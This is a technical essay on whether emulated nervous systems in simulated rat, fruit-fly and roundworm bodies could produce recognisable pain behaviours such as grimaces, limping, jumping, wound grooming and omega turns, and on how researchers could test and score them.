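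Eyelids and ears are probably the easiest parts to add, because rigid pieces on hinges would roughly reproduce their movements. Cheeks are soft, but a modeller may not need to simulate soft tissue. A slight bulge has almost no effect on how the body moves, so the surface could blend between stored shapes as the muscles contract. The changes can be purely visual as long as the right motor neurons control them.

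Whiskers have the best existing simulation. SeNSE Lab's *WHISKiT Physics* models a rat's 56 whiskers, each as a chain of 20 stiff links joined by springs, and calculates the forces at each whisker's base. A grimace needs far less detail, but the detail would help if the emulated rat also had to feel with its whiskers. The whiskers follow published equations of motion, so a brain model cannot control them until someone replaces those equations with simulated muscles. *Tactile Modulation of Whisking via the Brainstem Loop* describes a model with all three groups of whisking muscles, which could be used for this.

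The most useful tool for measurements is Cheese3D, a mouse face tracker that Daruwalla and colleagues developed. Six cameras follow 27 points on the face 100 times a second, and software turns them into 17 measurements, such as the height of each eye and the angle of each ear. Compared with a 3D scanner, the tracker was typically off by about 5 degrees for ear angle, which averaged 161 degrees, and by more than half the average value for the volume of the nose bulge. The 17 measurements also leave out the cheeks and the angle of the whiskers, so the tracker could supply data for eyelids and ears more readily than for a whole grimace.

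Bolaños and colleagues' 2021 virtual mouse is of limited use for simulating grimaces. It has a jointed skeleton for animation and a realistic surface, and its makers used it to train software that tracks living mice. The Transmitter's *Virtual mouse helps scientists track behavior* reports that this worked about as well as training on 200 hand-labelled frames. But the 28 markers were on the spine and left limbs, not the face. An animator could add facial movements to the surface, but the virtual mouse does not show how facial muscles would produce them.

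The modeller would still need data linking muscle activity to visible movement. Researchers could collect it by recording from fine wires implanted in the facial muscles of living rats while filming the rats' faces. The levator auris longus looks like a good muscle to start with, because it is broad and thin enough for an array of electrodes on its surface.

### Reading a grimace from motor neurons

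An observer may not need a face at all. If the emulation includes the facial motor nucleus, a program could read the commands for a grimace directly. It would group the motor neurons by muscle, estimate how active each muscle would be, and work out how far each part of the face would have moved. For the eyelids, the simplest version is

*d* = *c*₁Δ*a*_close − *c*₂Δ*a*_lift

where *d* is how far the lids narrow, Δ*a*_close and Δ*a*_lift are the changes in activity of the closing and lifting muscles, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are how far the lids move when each muscle goes from rest to full activity.

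This method could avoid some of the mistakes that scorers make with photographs. Suppose both constants are 2 mm. A rat that squeezes its eyes by raising the closing muscle's activity by 0.5 narrows them by 1 mm. So does a drowsy rat that lets the lifting muscle's activity fall by 0.5. The two rats could look the same in a photograph, but their motor neuron activity would differ.

The equation assumes that doubling a muscle's activity doubles the movement. Data from Daruwalla and colleagues allow a rough test of this. They stimulated the brainstem of an anaesthetised mouse with different currents and measured how far its eyelid moved. The last column below shows the movement expected if it were proportional to current, calculated from the 5 microamp result.

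| Current (microamps) | Measured movement (micrometres) | Proportional prediction (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 36 |
| 2 | 55 | 72 |
| 5 | 179 | 179 |
| 10 | 199 | 359 |

The prediction is too high at both ends, by 80% at 10 microamps. Part of the error may come from the method of stimulation, because electric current also excites other cells nearby and is only a crude substitute for the activity of motor neurons. Still, a program that assumed proportional movement could make a slight squint look severe. It would need a curve fitted to measurements instead of a single constant.

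Daruwalla and colleagues also recorded neurons in awake mice and found that a single facial measurement could explain up to 30% of the variation in a neuron's firing. These neurons were in the pontine reticular nucleus, outside the facial motor nucleus. The result is encouraging, but we cannot infer from it how accurately motor neurons would predict a grimace.

*Facial expression recognition through muscle synergies* used recordings from facial muscles to estimate how far points on the skin moved as human volunteers made different expressions. In every participant, three patterns of activity accounted for at least 90% of the variation in activity across seven muscles. If rats are similar, a program might not need recordings from all 20 muscles. However, volunteers making expressions on request may use simpler patterns than animals in pain.

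A proper test of the program would use living rats with electrodes in their facial muscles. Researchers could inflame a paw, film the face and ask people to score the pictures. They would fit the program on some of the rats and see whether it could predict the scores of the rest from muscle activity alone. It should also give low scores to healthy rats that are sleeping, grooming or chewing, and give injured rats lower scores after morphine than before. If the program passed, researchers could apply it to an emulation with some confidence, at least for the injuries they had tested.

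A rat without a face would also lack the effects of grimacing. The mouse scale's developers suggest that a grimace may reduce pain by limiting what the animal senses. A living rat lets in less light when it narrows its eyes, but Rat v2's camera would keep sending the brain a full picture. A modeller could fix this by darkening the image whenever the eyelid motor neurons signalled the eyes to close. The feeling of tightened skin or flattened whiskers would be harder to supply.

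### Expressions chosen by the designer

An artist and a programmer could easily make Rat v2 look as if it were in pain. The artist would draw a second version of its face, with narrowed eyes and flat cheeks, and the programmer would display it whenever the emulated damage-sensing neurons were active. Trained scorers would probably give this face high grimace scores, but the scores would show only that those neurons were active.

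A careful modeller could make a similar mistake unintentionally, by adjusting the strength of each connection between muscle and skin until an injured rat looked right. The face would then grimace partly because its designer expected it to. It would be better to set these strengths using blinking, sniffing, whisking and chewing, and then keep them fixed when simulating an injury. That way, any grimace that appeared would not be the result of adjusting the face to produce one.

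The modeller should also send random but realistic patterns of muscle activity to the finished face. If scorers saw pain in a large share of the resulting pictures, the face would produce grimaces too easily.

A single "pain" control that moved all the parts together would also cause a problem because rodents' faces change for reasons other than pain. Dolensek, Gehrlach and colleagues (2020), in *Facial expressions of emotion states and their neuronal correlates in mice*, trained software to distinguish several kinds of expression, and also produced expressions by manipulating brain circuits involved in emotion. *Cracking the Valence Code* found that the ears were especially useful for distinguishing subtly different emotional states. An emulated mouse that could only switch between a neutral face and a grimace might appear to be in pain when it had tasted something bitter.

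### Scoring rendered faces

Scorers trained on photographs could probably recognise narrowed eyes on a rendered rat, but they would have more trouble with fine details such as the wrinkle around a mouse's eye or the crease in a rat's cheek. Fur and whiskers also matter, since scorers look for whiskers that bunch together. A modeller would have to draw all these features accurately even in a healthy animal, or the baseline score would be wrong.

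Automated scorers would probably do worse at first. *GrimACE* reports that such programs already transfer poorly between laboratories with different cameras and boxes. Its network isn't restricted to a fixed list of facial regions, so it could respond to a head implant, stitches or wet fur. A rendered animal differs from the training photographs in almost every patch of fur, and the network might treat some of those differences as signs of pain.

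One possible remedy is software that makes rendered pictures look more like photographs, as was done for the virtual mouse's training videos. This is risky for grimace scoring because a program that has learned what real mice look like might slightly close an eye or move an ear while adding realistic fur, and those small changes are what the scorer is trying to measure.

Software that tracks landmarks should transfer more easily to simulation. *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors* (2026) describes a network that places 13 points on the face of a freely moving mouse and calculates six measurements from them. A program could take the same measurements from the positions of the simulated eyelids, ears and nose, without using a picture. This would remove errors caused by lighting and fur, but not those caused by an inaccurate model of the face.

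Researchers could check any of these scorers by tracking a mouse's face before and after a painful procedure, making the rendered face repeat the movements, and scoring the video and the rendering separately. If the scores matched, the scorer could handle rendered faces. Cheese3D can track the eyes and ears of mice whose heads are held still. However, the simulated body closest to having a usable face is a rat, so researchers would first have to adapt the tracker to rats.

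## What the simulated fly can show

Insects respond to injury mostly with their legs, which are also the most detailed part of the simulated flies. A fly cannot narrow its eyes or round its back as a rat in pain does. Researchers have already mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, so the fly could be among the first animals whose nervous system is faithfully emulated and put in a simulated body.

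### How insects respond to harm

Fruit fly larvae roll sideways when a probe heated to 46°C touches them, according to *The Genetics of Neuropathic Pain from Model Organisms to Clinical Application*. Adult flies jump in response to heat. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) put adults on a hot plate in groups of ten. The flies made few escape attempts at temperatures up to 38°C, but at 42°C each made about three a minute.

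The researchers then cut off the right middle leg of healthy flies and tested them again at 38°C. Nothing changed for two days, but by the fifth day the injured flies were jumping much more than uninjured ones. The effect peaked by the seventh day and lasted more than three weeks. Their response at 42°C did not change significantly, and they moved around as fast as before. Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026) repeated the experiment in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* and also found more jumping at 38°C after seven days but not after one. Some of their flies rolled over or had what looked like seizures. A program that used the timing of each fly's jumps and rolls correctly classified flies as injured or uninjured 80% of the time.

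This hypersensitivity depends on slow changes in the nervous system. Khuong and colleagues found that the injury killed about 40% of the inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and that preventing these deaths kept the flies' sensitivity normal. Prokhorenko and Smyth also prevented the hypersensitivity by blocking calcium signals in astrocytes, which are support cells rather than neurons. An emulation with fixed wiring and no astrocytes would probably never develop the hypersensitivity, however realistic its body. A modeller could delete the inhibitory neurons by hand, but the extra jumping would then show little more than the effect of deleting them.

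In *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (2025), Jones, Sustar and colleagues used light to switch on damage-sensing neurons in the abdomens of adult flies. The flies ran and jumped, and for at least 30 seconds after the light went off, they avoided the part of the arena where the neurons had been switched on. Flies walking on a ball sped up after 100 milliseconds on average, and jumps came after 480 milliseconds.

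Bumblebees also tend a hurt spot. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) touched one antenna of some bees with a soldering iron heated to 65°C, touched others with the same iron unheated, and left the rest untouched. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.8 seconds. After an unheated touch, the times were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, not a significant difference. But over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more whether or not the iron had been hot, so the response to heat itself was brief. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* describes a similar result from a fully blinded experiment.

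At least one insect species also limps after an injury. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, burned the foot of one middle leg in black garden ants. Twenty minutes after the anaesthetic, 43% of the burned ants limped, compared with 3% of ants that had the same procedure without the burn. A day later, 20% of the burned ants still limped, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

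### Whether these responses indicate pain

The bees that Gibbons and colleagues studied and the limping ants are good evidence against the claim that insects ignore their injuries and go on walking, feeding and mating. Sceptics have long used this claim to argue that insects do not feel pain, but Gibbons and colleagues point out that it rested on anecdotes. Insects could still protect an injury without feeling anything.

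Gibbons and colleagues use a list of eight criteria for pain in animals, one of which is self-protection. By their count, bees and their relatives now meet five. ScienceAlert reports that the cricket researchers also counted five for crickets. Gibbons and colleagues also argue that an animal may need its brain to aim grooming at the injured spot, which would make the behaviour more than a simple reflex.

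The experiments by Jones and colleagues weaken that last argument. When they removed flies' heads and switched on the same abdominal neurons, the flies kicked and groomed the abdomen. So a fly can direct grooming to roughly the right place without a brain. The bees' grooming must have involved the brain, because the antennal nerves lead straight into it, but brains also control reflexes. Running is different, because the headless flies never walked in a coordinated way. Khuong and colleagues found that stimulating a leg triggered the escape response only if the brain was working.

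*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment in which prawns groomed an antenna less after an irritant if the antenna had first received a local anaesthetic. This links the grooming to the damage signal, but it does not show whether the grooming is a reflex or a response to pain, because the anaesthetic stops the signal before it can cause either.

An observer could disconnect an emulated fly's brain from its nerve cord, repeat the stimulus, and then reconnect the brain. If the fly groomed its abdomen equally well with and without the brain connected, the observer could learn very little about the brain from the grooming.

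Insects have no equivalent of a grimace scale because their faces are rigid, but they can move their mouthparts. *Bees 'facial expressions' may be a sign of their inner lives* (Barron, 2026) describes bumblebees that kept extending their tongues after a drop of sugar water, but shook their heads and wiped their tongues after salty water. Dehydrated bees reacted to the salty water as if it were sweet. These movements are responses to taste, and nobody has yet turned them into a measure of pain.

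### Two simulated flies

NeuroMechFly is a simulated fly based on an X-ray scan of an adult female fruit fly. Its body is divided into 65 segments, with joints at the head, antennae, mouthparts, wings, abdomen, legs and halteres, the small club-shaped organs that flies use for balance.

Each leg has seven degrees of freedom: three at the joint with the body, two at the next joint down, one at the joint between the long segments (the femur and tibia), and one at the foot. The developers first used six, the number in earlier descriptions, but the simulated legs then strayed noticeably from the filmed ones during walking and grooming. Adding a rotation near the top of the leg reduced the error.

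A simulated body may have joints that it cannot move. The original walking and grooming simulations held the head, antennae, mouthparts, wings, halteres and abdomen in a fixed natural pose. The usual setup drives only the legs, which have 42 degrees of freedom in total. An emulated fly could therefore have a jointed abdomen but be unable to curl it until someone added actuators.

Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues moved the body to the MuJoCo physics engine and added senses in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*. Each eye has 721 simulated facets, and odour sensors sit on the antennae and mouthparts. The feet can stick to surfaces, which lets the fly walk up walls. Without this adhesion it slipped on slopes as gentle as 30 degrees.

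The simulation also outputs ground contacts and the angle, speed and torque of each joint, but it has no sensors for heat or tissue damage. To repeat the hot-plate test, a modeller would have to activate the emulated heat-sensing neurons directly. This activation should stop whenever the fly's feet leave the floor, so that jumping brings relief.

Flybody is a separate model of the adult fly, with 67 segments and 102 degrees of freedom, built for flight as well as walking. Flies often take off when threatened, so an emulation that could drive the wings would be able to show more of an escape. Both fly models normally use position or torque actuators instead of muscles, so muscle tension is as hard to represent in them as in the simulated rats.

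### Muscles for the front leg

*Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (Özdil, Ning and colleagues, 2025) adds Hill-type muscles to NeuroMechFly's front legs. A real fly leg has about 19 muscles. The model represents 12 muscle groups with 15 muscle-tendon units, seven in the thorax and the rest in the upper leg. It leaves out the muscles in the tibia, so it cannot show how a fly would curl or tense a sore foot.

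Özdil and colleagues traced the muscles in X-ray scans of three flies' legs in different postures. They estimated each muscle's maximum force by multiplying its cross-sectional area by 28 millinewtons per square millimetre, a value between published figures for the fly's jump and flight muscles. A muscle with an area of 0.001 mm² could then pull with a force of 28 micronewtons, almost three times the weight of a 1 mg fly.

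Many other values were uncertain, so the researchers searched for ones that reproduced filmed movements. For each set of values, their software calculated the muscle activations that should produce the filmed joint angles. It then ran the simulation with those activations and measured how far the leg's movement differed from the film. The search program kept the better sets and varied them, testing 200 in each of 40 rounds. Özdil and colleagues kept only solutions that worked for both walking and antennal grooming, which makes it less likely that the values fit one movement by accident.

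Two opposing fitted muscles near the top of the leg alternated during walking, but their activity overlapped during grooming. An observer who sees both muscles active at once in an emulated fly should therefore check whether it is grooming before concluding that it is guarding the leg.

Özdil and colleagues also trained a controller to drive the muscles, using legs with and without springiness and damping in the joints. The controller learned fastest with both, but by the end of training the movements looked the same in every version. A modeller could therefore give the joints unrealistic properties and not notice from how the fly walks. The mistake might appear only when the fly relaxed its muscles or someone pushed on its leg.

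### Limping

On average, a walking fly's legs have to support its weight, as a rat's do. If six legs share the load equally, each carries a sixth of the weight. If the fly loses one leg, the other five each carry a fifth, which is 20% more.

In *Deep imitation learning for neuromechanical control*, Abe, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a controller that had learned to copy the walking of real flies. They confirmed that the forces under the simulated feet closely matched measurements from living flies. When they simulated walking without the left front leg, the vertical force per leg rose significantly. This is evidence that the physics is realistic, but not evidence of pain, because a fly walking on five legs has to put more weight on them whether or not it feels pain.

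Leg loss also changes which legs can support the body. Flies often walk with a tripod gait, in which the front and hind legs on one side and the middle leg on the other stay down while the other three swing. A fly without its left front leg has only two feet in one of its tripods, and it may tip unless it changes the timing of its steps. NeuroMechFly v2 could partly hide this problem because its sticky feet can pull the body down as well as hold it up.

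Experiments on living insects suggest that amputation is the wrong way to test for a painful limp. Flies that lost a leg moved at normal speed, and Vorjans and colleagues found that ants without a foot generally moved much like uninjured ants. The ants that limped had burned feet that were still attached, though they may have limped partly because those feet no longer worked properly. The better test for an emulated fly is therefore the one suggested for the rat, which is to send a damage signal from a healthy leg.

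The simulated bodies have the joints needed to take weight off a sore leg. NeuroMechFly v2 reports contact forces, but these include adhesion, which presses the foot against the floor. If the foot of a sore leg registers 12 micronewtons and adhesion accounts for 10, the leg is supporting only 2. The fly could take most of the weight off that leg with little change in the raw reading, so an observer has to allow for adhesion.

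The walking controller is a bigger obstacle. In the version that Wang-Chen and colleagues use for navigation, the brain sends one signal for each side of the body. The signal for the left side changes the steps of all three left legs, so the fly can turn but cannot favour one leg.

### Withdrawing a leg and jumping

Withdrawing a leg is probably the easiest of these behaviours to simulate. The joints have enough freedom to fold a leg against the body, and the other five legs can hold the fly up. But the foot must first detach from the floor. The walking controller switches adhesion off when a leg swings forwards, but an emulated brain might pull a leg back at some other point in the stride. If nothing switched the adhesion off, the foot could stay stuck while the leg pulled against it, and an observer might think the fly had ignored the stimulus.

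A jump takes much more force. If a fly accelerates steadily as it pushes its body up by 1 mm, and leaves the ground at half a metre per second, the push lasts 4 milliseconds and the legs press on the floor with nearly 14 times the fly's weight. Actuators set up for walking may not be strong enough. An emulated fly that tried to jump with weak actuators might only stand a little taller for a moment, and an observer counting jumps would record none.

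A modeller can test this without simulating a brain, by commanding both middle legs to straighten at once. Raising the force limits would probably be enough to get the fly off the floor. Simulating the jump with muscles would take longer, because living flies jump with a large muscle in each middle leg, and Özdil and colleagues modelled only the front-leg muscles.

The emulated brain must also be able to send signals to those legs. Jones and colleagues identified a group of neurons that carries damage signals from the nerve cord to the brain and connects strongly to the giant fibres, which trigger rapid take-off. Activating these neurons made living flies jump. In the Eon Systems fly, by contrast, escape signals do not yet reach the legs.

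Observers could count attempted jumps even if the body never left the floor. Khuong and colleagues detected escape responses by recording from a flight muscle at the end of the escape circuit. In an emulation, observers could record the activity of the motor neurons that drive this muscle, then compare the number of attempts per minute with the hot-plate results from living flies.

### Grooming a wound

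The simulated fly, NeuroMechFly, is better suited to wound tending than the simulated rat because it can represent contact between its own body parts. When the developers replayed filmed antennal grooming, the front legs and antennae pressed on each other with forces of up to about three times the fly's weight. Contact between the feet and antennae depended on the detailed shapes of the scanned parts, and it disappeared when the developers replaced those parts with simple sticks.

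Wang-Chen and colleagues improved the antennae further. They divided each one into three jointed segments that can bend when a leg brushes past, and the simulation can measure how far they bend. A modeller could pass this measurement to the emulated touch neurons, so the fly would sense some of its own grooming. Elsewhere on the body, the fly, like the rat, has no touch signal from the skin around a wound.

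The bumblebee experiment would be easy to repeat in this body. A modeller could briefly activate the heat-sensing neurons of one antenna and use the physics engine to time every contact between the front legs and each antenna, so nobody would have to judge from a video which antenna the fly was touching. For the control, the modeller would activate only the touch neurons instead of using an unheated iron.

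The expected result is less clear. Bees and crickets groom a heated antenna, but a fruit fly might not, so researchers would first have to run the same experiment on living flies. They would also need to look at the first few minutes separately, because the effect in bees disappeared when Gibbons and colleagues analysed the whole 25 minutes.

Using the muscle-driven front legs would currently make this test worse. Özdil and colleagues left out contact forces between body parts, so a front leg could pass through an antenna without bending it. Their calculated muscle activations for grooming also leave out the effort of pushing against the head. Combining their muscles with NeuroMechFly's contact rules seems like an obvious next step, though the muscle values might then need refitting.

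### Lying collapsed

A badly hurt fly might stop holding itself up. Whether a simulated fly can do this depends on what its joints do when the brain sends no commands.

Wang, Babski and colleagues (2025), in *Passive muscle forces in Drosophila are large but insufficient*, measured how strongly a living fly's leg joints resist movement when the muscles are inactive. They used flies whose motor neurons switch off under green light, attached a small weight to one leg, and tilted the fly to change the pull of gravity. Each joint behaved like a spring, with a torque of

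τ = *κ*(*θ*₀ − *θ*)

where *θ* is the joint angle, *θ*₀ is the angle at which the relaxed joint rests, and *κ* is its stiffness. These springs easily held up the leg itself, but they were about 70 times too weak to support the fly.

The researchers checked this in two ways. A simulated fly with the measured stiffness fell within 20 milliseconds, and it needed about 40 times that stiffness to stay just clear of the ground. They also switched off the motor neurons of eight living flies as they stood, and the flies fell in all 92 trials. The journal's editors rated the evidence as incomplete, partly because the genetic method may affect other neurons and the mechanical model is simplified. But even a large error in the measured stiffness would leave it too low to hold the fly up, and the living flies' falls are hard to explain any other way.

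Living flies took longer to fall than the simulated one because muscle force takes time to fade. Wang and colleagues described the total supporting force as

*f*(*t*) = *f*ₐ*e*^(−*t*/*T*) + *f*ₚ

where *f*ₐ is the starting force from the muscles, *f*ₚ is the passive force, and *T* is about 100 milliseconds. If *f*ₚ counts as 1 and a fly begins with a muscle force of 90, the total drops to 40 after about 84 milliseconds. A fly that stands lower and begins with 60 gets there in about 43. This agrees with the researchers' observation that flies standing higher took longer to start falling.

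If an emulated brain controlling NeuroMechFly through position actuators stopped firing, the actuators would hold their last target angles and the fly would keep standing. An observer could mistake a fly with no brain activity for a healthy one at rest. With torque actuators or muscles, the fly would collapse, which is more realistic but still ambiguous, because a broken connection between brain and body would cause the same collapse.

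If a modeller enables floor contact only for the legs, a collapsing fly's thorax and abdomen will sink through the floor.

Experiments on living insects give some reason for caution in interpreting stillness. Twenty minutes after the anaesthetic, the burned ants moved 9% of the time and the unburned ants 38%, but both groups were much more active the next day. Many ants in both groups had also curled their abdomens, which Vorjans and colleagues attribute to the anaesthetic or handling. An emulated fly needs a similar comparison, in which the modeller pauses and restarts the simulation or resets the body without sending any damage signal.

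### Rolling

Neither adult body can reproduce the larva's escape roll. A larva has no legs and rolls by bending its soft body into a curve while muscle contractions travel around its circumference. The adult models have rigid segments, and most of their actuators are in the legs. The rolling that Prokhorenko and Smyth saw in a few injured adults is a different movement, and a simulated adult might reproduce it if its wings and back could touch the floor.

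Researchers have built models of larval crawling, but these usually treat the body as a chain of masses and springs that can move only along a line or within a plane, so it cannot roll over. To simulate rolling, a modeller would need a soft three-dimensional tube with separate muscles around each segment and friction against the floor. This would be worth doing because rolling is easy to recognise and researchers already know how larvae respond to a range of temperatures. For example, Vorjans and colleagues describe experiments in which ultraviolet damage to the skin made larvae roll sooner when something hot touched them, an effect that lasted about a day.

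## What the simulated worm can show

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and, like a fly larva, has a soft body with no legs. It responds to harm almost entirely by crawling and bending, so its body is much easier to simulate than a rat's. Researchers have also mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite, the sex they usually study.

### How a worm escapes

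A worm on a dish of agar gel lies on its side and crawls by sending waves of bending from head to tail. If something touches the front of its body, or its head meets heat or a repellent chemical, it stops and sends the waves from tail to head, which moves it backwards. It often then makes an omega turn, a bend so deep that the head comes close to the tail and the body looks like the Greek letter Ω, and crawls away in a new direction. A touch near the tail makes it hurry forwards.

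The ALM and AVM neurons detect a gentle touch at the front of the worm, and PLM neurons detect one at the rear. ASH neurons respond to many repellents and to a touch on the nose, while AFD and FLP neurons help detect harmful heat. The signals pass to a few command neurons, which control the motor neurons. In the traditional account, AVA, AVD and AVE drive backward crawling, and AVB and PVC drive forward crawling.

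Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* that this division is too simple. Their simulated worm needed its AVA neurons to move forwards after a touch on the tail. They tested this by killing the same neurons in living worms and touching the worms' tails with a hair. Normal worms crawled forwards at about 0.14 mm per second for at least ten seconds. Worms without AVA averaged 0.019 mm per second, close to the simulation's 0.013, and 16 of the 26 backed towards the hair for at least a second. An emulated worm with one faulty type of neuron might therefore move towards a harmful stimulus even if its body worked perfectly.

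Experience and hunger change these responses. If a researcher repeatedly taps the dish, the worm reverses less often and less far, and after widely spaced training this change can last a day or more. A strong tap can also make a worm more responsive to a repellent for a while. Hungry worms are more willing to cross a repellent barrier to reach food. An emulation with fixed connection strengths and no chemical signals for hunger would probably escape the same way every time.

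### Is the escape a pain behaviour?

The best argument for calling the worm's avoidance response a pain behaviour is that the response is flexible. A worm that weighs a repellent against food is doing more than pulling away automatically. Opioid drugs also alter how worms respond to some noxious chemicals, as they do in mammals.

ASH sensory neurons connect directly to the command neuron AVA, so a signal can reach a motor neuron through a single cell in between. Changes in the strength of a few connections could explain why the worm stops reacting to taps, and hunger could adjust the same circuit without the worm feeling anything. Sessle and Murray argue that a stimulus triggers jaw and belly reflexes whether or not the animal feels pain. Their argument applies at least as well to the worm's escape, which is therefore weak evidence of pain, though good evidence of nociception.

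Worms also lack some of the behaviours that strengthen the case for pain in other animals. Bees groom a heated antenna, but worms have no limbs to tend a wound with, so the lack of wound tending is almost no evidence about whether they feel pain.

### How each body bends

OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole worm cell by cell, built a body called Sibernetic from about 100,000 particles. Some represent liquid, some the elastic body wall, and some the surfaces around the worm. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *DD001*, describe how it works. Springs join neighbouring particles in the wall, and each spring pulls with a force of

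*F* = *k*(*r* − *L*₀)

where *r* is its length, *L*₀ its resting length and *k* its stiffness. The wall contains 95 muscles in four long bundles, two along the back and two along the belly. A muscle command raises the stiffness of that muscle's springs:

*k* = *k*₀(1 + *am*)

where *k*₀ is the resting stiffness, *a* the muscle's activation and *m* a constant that sets its strength. By this rule, a spring already at its resting length would not pull at all, however stiff it became. The liquid inside the worm presses outwards and can keep the springs stretched. When the muscles along the back stiffen, that side shortens, the nearly incompressible liquid pushes the other side out, and the worm bends. OpenWorm tried a body of masses and springs without liquid in early prototypes and abandoned it, because crawling needs fluid pressure to work against the muscles.

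BAAIWorm (2024) has a body made of 3,341 tetrahedra, which are small solid pyramids that share corners. It has 96 muscles, one more than a real worm, because its developers gave each of the four bundles 24 muscles for symmetry, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. An active muscle shortens its part of the mesh. The software then alternates between calculating the shape each tetrahedron would take on its own and moving the shared corners to the best compromise between those shapes. If one side shortens more than the other, the body bends. The surrounding fluid acts only as thrust and drag on the surface. The model omits internal fluid pressure, but it runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

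The third body is the simplest. Zhang and colleagues used a chain of 25 rigid segments and 24 joints in MIMIC-MJX, the imitation software described earlier. Four muscles cross each joint, except at the tail, where one is missing, making 95. Roughly, the torque at a joint is

τ = *r*(*F*_DL + *F*_DR − *F*_VL − *F*_VR)

where *r* is the muscles' leverage, D and V stand for the back and belly, and L and R for left and right. The joint bends towards whichever side pulls harder. Unlike the torque-driven rat, this worm can also stiffen a joint by pulling equally on both sides. However, the chain moves only in a flat plane. Pulling with the left muscles instead of the right makes no difference, and the worm cannot lift its head.

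### Backing up, pulling away and thrashing

All three bodies can reverse easily, since reversing uses the same bends as forward crawling in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues trained their controller on recordings of both movements. But a sudden reversal may need stronger muscles than ordinary crawling. Sibernetic's maximum muscle force is 2.7 nanonewtons, near the bottom of the experimental range of 1.4 to 9.6 nanonewtons. A modeller might have to raise it before judging whether an emulated worm's escape was feeble.

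Head withdrawal is a smaller movement, in which the worm jerks its head away from a touch on the nose. Sibernetic can bend its head in any direction and can shorten its body by contracting all four muscle bundles together. BAAIWorm's mesh should be able to do both. The chain can bend its head towards its back or belly, but its rigid segments cannot shorten. If the chain were lying on its side and were touched from above, it could move its head sideways or reverse, but it could not duck.

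Prolonged thrashing is harder to interpret than to simulate, because worms also thrash to swim. A worm in water normally thrashes from side to side about 1.7 times a second, and Sibernetic reproduces this well, at 1.76 to 1.83 strokes a second. Kim and colleagues kept the stimulation of their simulated neurons the same and changed only the properties of the surrounding fluid. The worm made S-shaped crawling waves in the thicker fluid and C-shaped swimming strokes in the thinner one. Anyone who sees an emulated worm thrashing should therefore check the fluid settings before looking for a pain signal.

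The chain's simulation includes a floor but no water. Its controller issues ten commands a second, or about six per swimming stroke, which is probably enough for a rough imitation of thrashing. The duration of the thrashing would also be a poor guide to the worm's state, because Sibernetic's muscle rule has no term for fatigue and its worm could keep thrashing long after a living one had tired.

### Can the worm curl until it touches itself?

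An omega turn is the hardest movement for the simulated body to make. If the chain's 25 segments are equally long and every joint bends by the same amount, the head meets the tail when each joint bends by 14.4 degrees. A real omega turn concentrates the bend in part of the body, and a half-circle spread over 11 joints would require about 16 degrees at each. Joint limits of 20 degrees would allow either shape.

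To bend, a soft body has to shorten on one side and stretch on the other. If a worm 1 mm long and 0.05 mm wide, roughly the average width of an adult, curls into a full ring, its outer edge is 2π × 0.05 mm, or about 0.31 mm, longer than its inner edge. Each side therefore has to change length by about 16%. A modeller could test Sibernetic or BAAIWorm by fully activating the muscles on one side and measuring whether that side shortens that much.

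Zhang and colleagues turned off contact between parts of the simulated worm, so even if it curls correctly, its head can pass through its tail. A living worm's head would slide along its body instead, which could change the direction in which the worm moves away.

Sibernetic should handle this contact without a special rule. The engine estimates the density around each particle from the masses of its neighbours, with closer ones weighted more, and pushes particles apart where they are too crowded. It does this for any particles within roughly a hundredth of a body length of each other, whether or not they belong to the same part of the worm. The springs form only at the start of the simulation, so a head that brushes the tail will not stick to it.

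The tetrahedra in BAAIWorm's body mesh are directly connected only where they share corners, so distant parts of the body can overlap unless the software also checks for collisions between them. The code is open, so anyone planning to study omega turns could curl up the simulated body and see whether it passes through itself.

| Movement | Sibernetic | BAAIWorm | Jointed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
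| Reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the controller has learned it |
| Omega turn | Yes, with self-contact | Probably, but self-contact needs checking | The shape, but the head can pass through the body |
| Head withdrawal | Bends in any direction and shortens | Probably the same | Bends in one plane only |
| Thrashing | Yes, in simulated liquid | Probably, with simplified fluid forces | The movement, but without liquid |

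### What the simulated worms have done

Most published results are still about crawling and swimming. Palyanov and Khayrulin list omega turns and body shortening among Sibernetic's validated behaviours, but they give supporting measurements only for crawling and swimming. Gleeson, Alicea and colleagues write in *The OpenWorm Project* that a demonstration of Sibernetic crawling used artificial waves of muscle contraction rather than signals from a simulated nervous system. *The embodied brain* (2026) reports that BAAIWorm, which does have a simulated nervous system, goes beyond plain crawling by zigzagging towards food much as living worms do, though this is not an escape behaviour.

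The chain's controller has learned to crawl forward and backward and to make slight turns. Zhang and colleagues left omega turns out of its training because current software is poor at tracking the posture of a tightly curled worm. The controller may therefore fail to make an omega turn even if the joints allow one.

A similar model called ElegansBot, also with 25 rods and 24 joints, has performed the whole escape. *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* measured the body's angles in a film of an escaping worm and used them as targets for the model's joints. The simulated worm crawled forwards, reversed, made an omega turn and crawled away along much the same path as the real one. A flat chain can therefore make the movements, but their sequence came from the film, not from a simulated brain. Matching the path also required friction values at least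 a hundred times lower than the published ones. The journal's editors objected that the paper had not justified using a flat model for a turn that happens in three dimensions.

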